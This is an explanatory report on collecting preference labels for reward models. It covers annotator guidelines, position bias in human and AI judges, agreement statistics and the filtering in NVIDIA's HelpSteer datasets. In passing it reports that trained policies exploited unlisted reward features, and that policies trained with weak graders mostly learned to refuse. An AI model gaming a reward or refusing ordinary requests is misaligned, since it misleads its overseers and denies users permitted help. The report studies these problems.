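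The rule-based model's advantage over the model without safety training was larger on unsafe prompts from real chats than in the table, where it looks small. On those prompts, Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, judged 95% of the rule-based model's responses safe, compared with 86% for the model without safety training and 99% for the model trained on human labels.

The method suits behaviour that divides into statements that are easy to check. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that an essay's quality does not divide this way, and suggest combining rules with human preferences. For example, a rule could forbid slang while human preferences determine the reward for coherence.

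### Four rules in place of "choose the better answer"

Written for human annotators, rules against four familiar shortcuts might look like this.

| Shortcut | Rule | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Ignore length itself. Credit what this user can use, and count repetition and filler against a response. | If both give the same useful information, choose the shorter. |
| Formatting | Read both as plain text first. Credit formatting only if it makes the content easier to use. | If neither is easier to use, mark a tie. |
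| Unsupported confidence | Check the claim before considering the tone. Credit certainty or doubt only as far as the evidence supports it. | If you cannot find out which is right, skip the pair. |
| Flattery | Give no credit for praise or agreement in itself. Judge whether the assessment is correct and useful. | If both reach the same correct verdict, choose the one with more specific reasons. |

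Each rule needs worked examples that compare two responses, because annotators may interpret words such as "filler" differently. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a university lecture by Zhao (2026), has a suitable example for padding. The prompt asks for a two- or three-sentence explanation of opportunity cost for a high school student. The shorter response defines it as what you give up when you make a choice and gives the example of spending $15 on lunch. The longer one uses the example of studying instead of going to a concert, then adds that the concept is fundamental to economics and helps explain personal and business decisions. The added sentence gives the student nothing useful, so the shorter response is better if the examples are equally clear.

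An annotator could reasonably object that the concert example is clearer because it names what the student misses. The guidelines should say how to handle that objection and include a pair in which the longer response is better. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, annotators should prefer an answer that gives separate times for soft and hard eggs to one that says "ten minutes". Without such pairs, annotators may learn to choose the shorter response. Several newer reward models already appear to overcorrect in this way.

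For formatting, suppose a user asks why bread dough needs to rest. One response explains in a sentence that resting relaxes the gluten, which makes the dough easier to shape. The other has three bullets, "relaxed gluten", "easier shaping" and "better bread". Labellers should prefer the sentence because the bullets leave out how the first point leads to the second. If the user asks how to change a tyre, they should prefer a numbered list. A stricter rule against lists would suppress something readers often want, since people in the counterfactual tests liked structure nearly as much as the reward models did.

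Whether an annotator should prefer the more confident response can depend entirely on the facts. Suppose a user asks when a small railway station opened. One response gives 1887, and the other gives "probably the 1880s" but adds that it cannot confirm the year. If the station opened in 1887, the first response is better because the second makes the user look further. If it opened in 1884, the second is better. An annotator who cannot find the records should skip the pair, but skipping removes the hardest questions from the data, which are the ones where a confident mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

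Flattery is easiest to show with feedback on a user's own work. Suppose a user shares a cover letter that names the wrong company. One response calls the letter heartfelt and suggests a shorter opening, while the other points out the wrong name and says the rest is clear. Annotators should prefer the second. But if a user shares a correct proof, they should prefer a response that confirms it over one that invents a weakness. If the guidelines contain only examples of unwelcome praise, annotators may start rewarding criticism for its own sake.

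### How a rule can overshoot

Tie-break rules need particular care because annotators can follow them much more consistently than they followed the habit the rules are meant to correct. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one has a list and 55% of annotators prefer it. A new rule is then added to the guidelines that plain text wins ties. If a share f of annotators follow the rule and the rest choose as before, the list wins 0.55 × (1 − f) of comparisons.

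If one annotator in ten follows the rule, the list wins 49.5% of the time and the bias almost disappears. If half of them follow it, the list wins only 27.5% of the time, and the reward gap is −0.97, nearly five times as large as the original bias and in the opposite direction. With that gap and an optimisation pressure of 10, a base policy that uses lists in half of its responses of this kind would end up using them in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

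Marking a tie avoids this if developers discard tied pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. Its interface encouraged annotators to give similar responses the same rank. The tie-break against padding described above carries the same risk as the one for plain text. The risk seems worth taking because padding wastes the reader's time, but the data must also contain many pairs in which the more detailed response is better and is labelled that way.

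Annotators may also check whether a response follows the rule instead of judging its quality, as they may have done with copied sentences in 2019. The check is faster, since counting bullet points takes a few seconds and judging an explanation can take minutes. Researchers can guard against this by recording the two judgments separately. InstructGPT's annotators gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults. If the overall ratings begin to follow one of those answers too closely, researchers can examine the response pairs to find out why.

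Even a well-balanced rule covers only what its writers thought of. Training may still reinforce an unlisted feature that raises the reward, as happened when length penalties led to less accurate answers.

### Whether instructions change the labels

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how different instructions affect labels and the resulting model. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still lists the effect of instructions on annotators as an open question. Coyne notes that minute changes in the wording of opinion surveys can substantially change people's answers, which gives reason to expect an effect. OpenAI's experience with hedging and refusals also suggests an effect, but the team did not give two groups different instructions for the same pairs in either case.

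*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes a controlled comparison of two task formats. 33 annotators from a graduate course labelled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, with two people labelling each pair. Each annotator rated responses individually from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the two responses in the same pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

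The researchers converted the individual ratings into preferences by checking which response had the higher score. Two annotators agreed on 54% of pairs under this method, compared with 59% when they chose between the responses directly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the converted ratings scored 0.38 and the direct choices 0.40, so neither format was clearly more reliable. When the same annotator labelled the same pair in both formats, the preferences matched only 60% of the time.

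Most of those mismatches were mild. Annotators reversed their choice in only 12% of cases, and in the other mismatches at least one of the two labels was "no preference". The experiment did not have people repeat a task in the same format, so some of the changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency. The 40% figure is therefore an upper estimate of how many labels the format itself changed.

The format also affected which pairs annotators strongly disagreed on, with an overlap of only about 25% between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the individual pair. Some of this variation would probably appear even if annotators repeated the task in the same format, but it is still a good reason to test guidelines in the exact format they will use, since people who agree about a pair when rating each response separately may disagree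 when they have to choose between the two.

Written guidelines can do only so much when annotators lack time or expertise. Telling annotators to check claims does little if they are rushed or paid by the item. Zhao lists two related failures: non-experts rating medical advice, and tired annotators defaulting to the first option after 200 pairs. The InstructGPT team told annotators to skip items outside their expertise, but some used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Such a rule depends on annotators recognising what they don't know and being able to skip items without losing pay.

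### Whose judgment the guidelines ask for

Coyne argues that nobody can say what good guidelines look like without first deciding why annotators' judgments should count, and distinguishes three possible answers.

In what Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to label everything themselves. The guidelines should teach annotators the designers' standard, with questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", and the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. Annotators can instead supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. A question about a fact should draw on what the annotator knows, while one about a community might ask whether most people would find a response offensive. If the designers disagree with a well-informed annotator about a fact, they have a reason to reconsider their view.

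The third possibility is that annotators have the authority to decide. A random or representative group of people might be entitled to settle a contested question, such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy, much as a legislature would. Giving them detailed rules about what to prefer, or removing those who disagree with the designers, would defeat the purpose of letting the group decide.

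What counts as a shortcut depends on whom the annotators represent. If they stand in for designers who want short answers, a preference for long ones is an error that a rule can correct, but if they represent the public, that preference may be what the project set out to learn. Coyne would usually leave style to the designers, partly because they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds, while factual accuracy calls for evidence. On that view, designers may write the rules on padding and formatting themselves, but the rule on confidence needs annotators who know the subject or can check the facts.

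Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose annotators who agreed with them. But their instructions did not specify whose idea of "helpful" to apply. For borderline cases, the researchers asked annotators which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites a personal preference. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, in which some labels follow the designers' standard and others follow the annotator's own. This may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though nobody has tested whether specifying the standard would reduce the disagreement.

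Coyne's classification of Sparrow's rules as requests for evidence is less convincing. Coyne classifies them this way because whether a response offers financial advice looks like a matter of fact. But DeepMind chose the rules and decided where general information ends and advice begins, so its annotators were also applying the designers' standard.

Coyne recommends labelling each quality separately, with its own annotators and guidelines. That would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it.

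### Guidelines as rubrics for AI annotators

Developers now also give AI annotators written criteria, usually called rubrics. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to a list of principles, and Anthropic trains it to imitate the revised responses. Later, an AI annotator uses one of the principles to choose between two responses to the same prompt, and its choices become preference labels. Zhao counts 16 principles, including one for choosing the least racist, sexist or socially biased response. This method shifts developers' work from labelling responses to writing principles.

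Broad principles leave the same questions open for an AI annotator as for a person. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the model. In Coyne's analysis, the model interprets the designers' principle using word meanings learned from its training text. Where a rubric has a gap, the labels therefore reflect the model's habits instead of a person's. AI annotators have strong habits, such as GPT-4's preference for formatted text.

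Mu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when asked about one specific feature than when asked to apply a whole policy. They also note that good instructions for people, with precise rules and examples, also suit a grader model. An improved rubric for the model applies to all the data at once, whereas changing human guidelines may mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. OpenAI reviewed a sample of its annotators' work every week to find gaps in the instructions, and had to explain what it meant by "diverse" responses.

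A precise rubric still needs a capable grader. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model grader judged 44% of statements correctly and the largest 94%. The policies trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse, because the graders' errors made training favour refusal over other behaviour. A model grader's misreading of a guideline can affect every response it scores, whereas a human labeller's affects only that person's share of the labels.

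Agreement between AI annotators offers little reassurance about this. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than people did, and interpreted this as a possible sign of bias and a lack of diversity. The models' choices between responses correlated only moderately with people's, and the models agreed little with people about how much better the preferred response was. Developers therefore still need human judgments to check a rubric, preferably from people who have not seen the grader's answers.

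## Presentation order: what randomising it fixes

Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of where or when it appears. For example, an annotator may favour the response on the left or the one they read last. A project can deal with this bias without relying on annotators to follow a written rule, by having a program randomise which response comes first. The annotator's habit then no longer favours any particular kind of response, so it adds noise to the labels instead of bias.

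### How order becomes a shortcut

Suppose that coming first helps a response as much as a reward advantage of 0.4. Labellers will then choose the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If a team compares a new model with an old one and its labelling tool always puts the new model's response first, training will add an undeserved 0.4 to the reward for the new model's style. At an optimisation pressure of 10, this multiplies the odds of that style by 55, so a base policy that uses it in half of its responses ends up using it in 98%.

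With random order, the new model's response wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 50%, so the false reward disappears. Real differences shrink only slightly. If one response is better by 1.0, it should win 73.1% of its comparisons. It wins 80.2% when it comes first and 64.6% when it comes second, or 72.4% on average, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.96.

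A stronger bias makes the labels less informative. If coming first adds 3 to a response's score, the better response wins 98% of the time in first place and 12% in second, which averages to 55%. The labels still favour it, but the score gap they imply falls to 0.20, and the team needs about twenty times as many labels as it would without the bias to distinguish that preference from an even split.

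### Fifteen AI judges

Most measurements of position bias come from AI annotators, because researchers can easily give a model the same pair in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families in more than 150,000 evaluations. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question, without seeing which models wrote them, and then judged the same pair with the answers swapped. The questions came from MTBench, which covers eight kinds of general task, and DevBench, which covers software development.

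The team used three measures. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it receives an identical prompt several times. If this is low, a different verdict after a swap may be chance. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 if the first position always wins to +1 if the second always does. The paper builds this score from several counts, but the formula simplifies to:

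preference fairness = (pairs where the second position won twice − pairs where the first position won twice) / all pairs

If a judge is consistent on 80 pairs out of 100, picks the first position both times on 15 and picks the second position both times on 5, its consistency is 0.80 and its fairness is −0.10. A fairness of 0 can mean that the judge ignores position, or that it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on equally many others.

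| Judge | Repetition stability, MTBench | Consistency, MTBench | Fairness, MTBench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
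| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

Even the most consistent judges on MTBench changed their verdict on 18% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, although they nearly always repeated their verdict on an identical prompt. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position on MTBench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on only 23% of DevBench pairs, worse than random choice, and favoured the second answer on nearly all the rest.

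Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers, rotating them so that each appeared once in every position. GPT-4o's consistency on MTBench fell from 76% to 68% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 70% to 34%. Some decline is expected, because a judge now has to pick the same answer three times instead of twice. Even so, position may also sway annotators who are asked to rank several responses at once.

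These judges are now old, but the bias still appears in newer tests. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, AI judges saw each pair of responses in both orders. They chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had the strongest bias.

Presentation order also biases models that produce preference labels for training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a test in which three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always chose the first summary and the other two nearly always chose the second, so replacing one annotator model with another could reverse the bias.

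Measuring a model's bias once and subtracting it from later labels would also be risky, because the bias can change between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which AI models chose between two texts. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time and then 49%. Randomising the order works even if nobody knows the size or direction of the bias.

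### Why close calls suffer most

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one answer was much better than the other. A fixed bonus for position would have this effect. If coming first is worth 0.4, it can decide a comparison when the answers differ by 0.1, but a difference of 2 will usually outweigh it.

But part of the correlation comes from how the team measured quality. They used each model's win rate according to the judges and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win. If all of a model's pairs were inconsistent, its win rate would be exactly 50%, and the team would record no quality gap, no matter how good or bad its answers were.

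Studies that define difficulty independently reach the same conclusion. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that AI models judging speech clips were more biased when the clips' quality ratings were closer. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino made questions harder by removing the passage that contained the answer. They also used pairs of WebGPT answers that people had rated, and pairs of Reddit replies where only one had changed the original poster's mind. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5, one of their five models, picked the right or preferred option.

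| Task | Right option first | Right option second |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the passage | 93% | 91% |
| Same question without the passage | 77% | 61% |
| WebGPT answers | 79% | 49% |
| Persuasive replies | 32% | 81% |

When each pair of WebGPT answers was shown in both orders, Gemini 1.5 chose the answer shown first about 65% of the time, a stronger bias than the 60/40 split in the first example. On the persuasive replies, all five models did better when the right option came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from online discussions, where a stronger argument often follows the one it rebuts. They withheld the original post, which made the choice especially hard.

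The quality of the options can also change which position a model favours. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to choose between closely matched résumés, and between paint colours for a child's room. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The threshold between good and poor varied. For résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only in the best of four quality tiers, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two.

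So an even split between positions is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. A model could choose the first option 50% of the time by favouring the first position on good pairs and the second on poor ones. Random order still protects the reward from this bias, because each kind of response comes first about half the time among both good and poor pairs.

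Yin and colleagues object that randomising does not fully remove order effects, because it only randomises which option benefits. This matters less for preference labels than for hiring, because training averages over thousands of labels, whereas a single applicant may lose a job because of the order of two résumés.

But averaging over both orders can't recover a preference smaller than the order effect if the judge always gives the same verdict for the same order. In the paper's example, option A is worth 5, option B is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without random variation, whichever option comes first wins, so randomising the order produces an even split and the slight preference for B is lost. If the first option's value also varies at random by up to 0.4 either way, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall.

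The researchers produced this variation by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0, position decided at least 98% of the choices between colours, although the team had picked pairs with no consistent winner. At a temperature of 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality tier showed a significant preference for one colour. AI annotators are commonly run at temperature 0, so they may turn many slight preferences into random choices.

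### Thin evidence about people

Much less is known about order effects when people label preferences. The clearest figures come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators' averaged verdict was a tie. Excluding ties, the second response won 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.13. Most of the difference came from pairs in which annotators rated one response only "slightly better", as we would expect if order mainly affects close calls.

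Wang and colleagues can't tell whether order caused annotators to prefer the second response. Annotators may have remembered it better, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would have ruled out model strength as the explanation.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured order bias by showing each pair of responses in both orders. People chose the position they favoured more both times for 20% of pairs, compared with 32% for Vicuna, an AI judge. But random clicking would give about 25% for each position, so the human result could reflect inconsistency without any preference for a position.

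A large experiment in an online labour market suggests that presentation order can affect labels, though it used a rating question instead of pairs of responses. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), raters saw six possible answers in random order and picked the first one 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected if order had no effect. The paper estimates that up to 10% to 13% of raters may simply have clicked the first answer. Others may have stopped reading once they found one that roughly fitted.

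None of these studies gives a rate that a labelling project could safely assume for its own annotators, but randomising the order takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

### Randomising, balancing and swapping

Randomising means deciding by chance which response comes first in each comparison. It needs no extra labels, but small samples can come out uneven. If a new model's response comes first in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 0.4 bonus for coming first raises its expected win rate from 50% to 52%. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the imbalance is usually negligible.

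Balancing removes that imbalance by putting each model's response first in exactly half of its comparisons. It doesn't need extra labels either, but the team has to decide in advance what to balance. A dataset balanced by model may still put the longer response first more often by chance. Teams can combine both methods by fixing how many times each model comes first and randomising which comparisons those are.

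Swapping means collecting a judgment for both orders of the same pair. Only swapping identifies which verdicts depend on order, but it doubles the labelling, so a fixed budget covers half as many pairs. It works well for AI annotators, but people may remember their first answer. If a different person judges the swapped pair, the verdict may change because of the person instead of the order.

A team that judges each pair in both orders also has to decide what to do with pairs that get inconsistent verdicts. Discarding them would have removed 38% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's MTBench pairs, probably including many of the closest ones, and left an easier dataset. Counting them as ties keeps them for evaluation, but many training methods drop ties. Averaging the two verdicts avoids both problems if the judge's answers vary enough to reveal slight preferences. For human labels, I would randomise the order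 of every pair and show a small sample in both orders to estimate how much order matters.

Presentation order can distort test results even when it is randomised in the training data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a model that read two replies together and predicted which one people preferred. The training data had the replies in random order, but the test always put the preferred reply first. The model had learned to favour the first reply, so its test accuracy reached 95.2% at one point, while its training accuracy rose only from 60% to 70%. The corrected test counts a prediction as right only if the model favours the preferred reply on average across both orders.

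An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, without information about which response an annotator read first. It can still have its own order bias. Fein and colleagues listed possible answers in the prompt, varied the position of the correct one, and found that all five reward models were more accurate with it in some positions than in others. The leading model's accuracy on school mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last in a sentence listing the options.

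This bias is separate from position bias in annotators, so shuffling the two responses on the annotator's screen would not affect it. Developers would have to shuffle the options inside the prompts instead. The researchers' method for removing a bias from a finished model reduced the 24-point gap only to 19 points. The tests also do not show that preference labels caused the bias, since reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions.

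### Length, names and earlier tasks

Randomising the order doesn't remove bias towards features of the response itself, such as length. Suppose annotators would choose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time if position had no effect, and coming first adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. With random order, the longer answer still wins 56.7% of the time. OpenAI's 2019 evaluations of summaries used random order, and annotators still preferred copied text. A judge that always chooses the answer with more bullet points would have perfect position consistency, because it would choose the same answer in either order.

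Hiding model names removes another cue. When Koo and colleagues replaced neutral labels with real model names, the share of pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same position twice rose from 23% to 79%, while Vicuna's fell from 49% to 32%. The researchers did not repeat this test with people, but the names are easy to hide, and Chatbot Arena does so until a visitor votes.

Other people's opinions should also be hidden from annotators. Koo and colleagues added a false statement that 85% of people preferred one of the responses. Their human annotators chose that response 47% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choices under the same scoring.

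Blinding is incomplete if the judge can recognise a model's style. *PRIMEAPE* examined how AI judges rated responses written by themselves or by related models. In nine of the twelve judge-writer pairings, the judge favoured the writer's responses by 5 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses but disfavoured those of GPT-4. A human annotator who uses one assistant every day might also recognise its phrasing.

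The order of tasks can also affect labels. After ten poor responses, a mediocre one may look good by contrast. Anchoring has the opposite effect, pulling later scores towards earlier ones. Both are bigger problems for ratings than for comparisons, since a shift in the annotator's standard affects both responses in a pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of people comparing text and audio responses, reports effects of both response order and a task's position in the session. There is little other evidence on these effects in preference labelling.

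Shuffling the items separately for each annotator keeps any one item from always following the same poor response or always reaching people when they are tired. If a team collects labels while the policy is training, annotators will see responses from newer versions later unless the order is mixed, and a gradual change in their standards could look like a change in the model. Mixing old and new responses in each batch separates the two, although each annotator's judgments will still depend somewhat on what they have just read.

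## Measuring agreement and settling disputes: HelpSteer2, MultiPref and PluriHarms

Annotators still disagree even when they have clear guidelines and see responses in random order. A team has to measure how often this happens, then decide whether to overrule an annotator, collect more labels or leave the dispute in the data. The agreement figures that teams often publish as evidence of quality can be high because annotators took the same shortcut, or because the team deleted conflicting labels.

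### What an agreement figure measures

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Part of it is luck. The most common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares raw agreement with the agreement the same two people would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of randomly ordered pairs. Each picks the first response about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If every pair has a right answer and the annotators' errors are independent, each is right about 89% of the time.

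Now suppose that both annotators always choose the longer answer, without considering quality. If the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, chance agreement is still 50%, but they agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1. The careful annotators in the first section, who each chose the better answer 90% of the time, would have a kappa of only 0.64, so a team that hired for high kappa would choose the annotators who ignored quality.

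High raw agreement can be just as misleading when one label is much more common than the rest. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges decide how far a set of retrieved passages supported each of 1,139 answers to legal questions. On average, any two judges gave the same label 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported", so the expected agreement by chance was 74.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 0.38.

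The uneven mix of labels lowers kappa even when annotators are accurate. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time about whether an answer is supported will agree on 90.5% of items, whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are supported, but 0.61 if 90% are. Kappas from datasets with different mixes are therefore hard to compare.

That doesn't fully explain the low figure for the legal answers. The same judges also marked whether each answer was legally correct, and they agreed 94.2% of the time. Chance agreement was again 74.7%, so kappa was 0.77. The published shares also imply that when one judge found a fault in an answer's support, another gave the same label at most about 44% of the time. Raw agreement looked high because the judges noticed no fault in most answers.

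Showing the two responses in random order keeps the choice between them close to an even split, so this problem mostly affects questions about rare faults, such as whether a response invents a source.

### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

NVIDIA publishes a series of preference datasets called HelpSteer. The first had one annotator per response. The second had several, because early tests suggested that agreement among annotators mattered for training (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*).

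About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, rated two responses to each prompt, one after the other. They scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated each sample, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, so roughly one in five needed the extra two. NVIDIA then kept the three annotations that agreed most for each sample.

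Scale also had at least two people review every annotation. It removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who regularly disagreed with others. During the project, the two companies clarified the guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. Finally, NVIDIA dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. The final dataset of 10,681 pairs excludes about half of all annotations.

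For scores on a scale, NVIDIA used a weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A disagreement between 0 and 4 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Quality rated | Initial labels | After clarification, review and keeping the closest three | After dropping disputed samples |
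|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Some of this improvement is probably real, because clearer guidelines should help people apply the same standard. But some of it comes from keeping only the labels that agree most. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always choose the same one, so keeping the closest three labels would produce perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 was smaller, because a five-point scale leaves more room to differ and most samples had only three annotators. NVIDIA combined all the changes in the middle column, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

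The last step raises agreement by design, and the effect can be large. In their comparison of two task formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 10% to 13% of items on which annotators differed most. Weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for individual ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for choices between responses, although no label had changed. They describe the filtered data as high quality, but the filter establishes only that the remaining items are less disputed.

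A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, a much larger dataset than HelpSteer2. A larger NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0% and led the benchmark in June 2024.

The agreement may not explain the improvement, because HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, and its responses came from much stronger and more varied models than those in the first dataset. Wang and colleagues do not report a model trained on the same data without the filtering, which would show whether the agreement was responsible.

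HelpSteer2 contains some evidence about whether annotators used length as a shortcut for judging helpfulness. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first dataset to 0.06, and the correlation between a response's length in characters and its helpfulness fell from 0.20 to 0.08. The team concludes that verbosity influenced annotators less. But the responses were also three times as long on average, which could explain some of the drop, because adding detail helps a terse answer more than a thorough one.

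### What HelpSteer3 changed

For the next edition, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA put more effort into choosing annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to label 40,476 pairs. Those who judged science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged other languages had to be fluent in them. Annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use AI tools.

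Annotators compared the responses directly, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, an intermediate edition. They chose a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified it in a sentence or two. They could also declare both responses invalid, and one such vote removed the pair. NVIDIA again collected three to five labels, kept the closest three, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three scores and rounded the result. The team counted a result of 0 as a tie, and it published the tied pairs but left them out of reward model training.

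Weighted kappa for the finished dataset is 0.89, but this is less impressive than it looks because the filtering rule limits how much the labels can disagree. Opposite preferences can remain among the three labels only as −1 and +1, which means both sides called the difference slight. Even if every retained pair had the largest disagreement the rule allows, a kappa calculated from the dataset's spread of preferences would still be at least about 0.65. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to recruitment, quality control and the filtering together, and do not report kappa from before the filtering.

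Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best. The team no longer used RewardBench, because leading models scored above 95% and some of its questions contained accidental clues to the right answer. In some mathematics questions, for example, the correct and incorrect responses had differently formatted final answers. These problems also weaken the 2024 RewardBench results as evidence for HelpSteer2.

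If all the annotators at a company learn the same habit, measuring their agreement with each other will not reveal it. In HelpSteer3, for example, Scale's annotators labelled everything except the non-English prompts, and they tended to call one response clearly better. Translated's annotators, who labelled the non-English prompts, more often called the difference slight. The team suspects that Scale may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the non-English prompts may also have been easier.

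### Voting and extra annotators

The simplest way to settle a dispute is a majority vote, which works well when annotators make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison, but for some comparisons Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels to test a majority vote of three annotators. Voting raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

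That is less than one would expect if the researchers' labels were the truth and each annotator was independently right 72% of the time. A vote of three would then be right 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81% of the time. Under the same assumptions, two annotators should agree with each other only 60% of the time, but they agreed 72% of the time, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The annotators may have made the same mistakes. If all three favour longer summaries, for example, a vote won't remove the error. Shared mistakes would explain both the small gain from voting and the annotators' high agreement with each other.

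Some comparisons may also have been harder than others. If annotators matched the researchers on 90% of easy comparisons and 54% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, the average would be 72% and a vote would raise it to 77%, as observed. Voting helps little on easy comparisons because annotators make few errors, and little on hard ones because each vote is close to a coin toss. But the annotators would then agree with each other only 66% of the time, still short of 72%.

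The researchers gave the same label as each other only 73% of the time, so they may have made mistakes too. Suppose there is a correct label, which nobody has recorded, and everyone makes errors independently. The agreement rates then imply that a researcher is right about 84% of the time and an annotator about 82%. Under the same assumption, two annotators should agree 71% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators should match a researcher 78% of the time. Both predictions are within about a point of what OpenAI measured.

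This last explanation fits best, although the 73% comes from a narrower set of comparisons and has a margin of 4 points. If it is correct, the vote was right about 92% of the time, which is more often than it seemed. But "right" here only means consistent with a standard that annotators and researchers share, so a taste common to both groups, such as their mild preference for copied text, would count as right.

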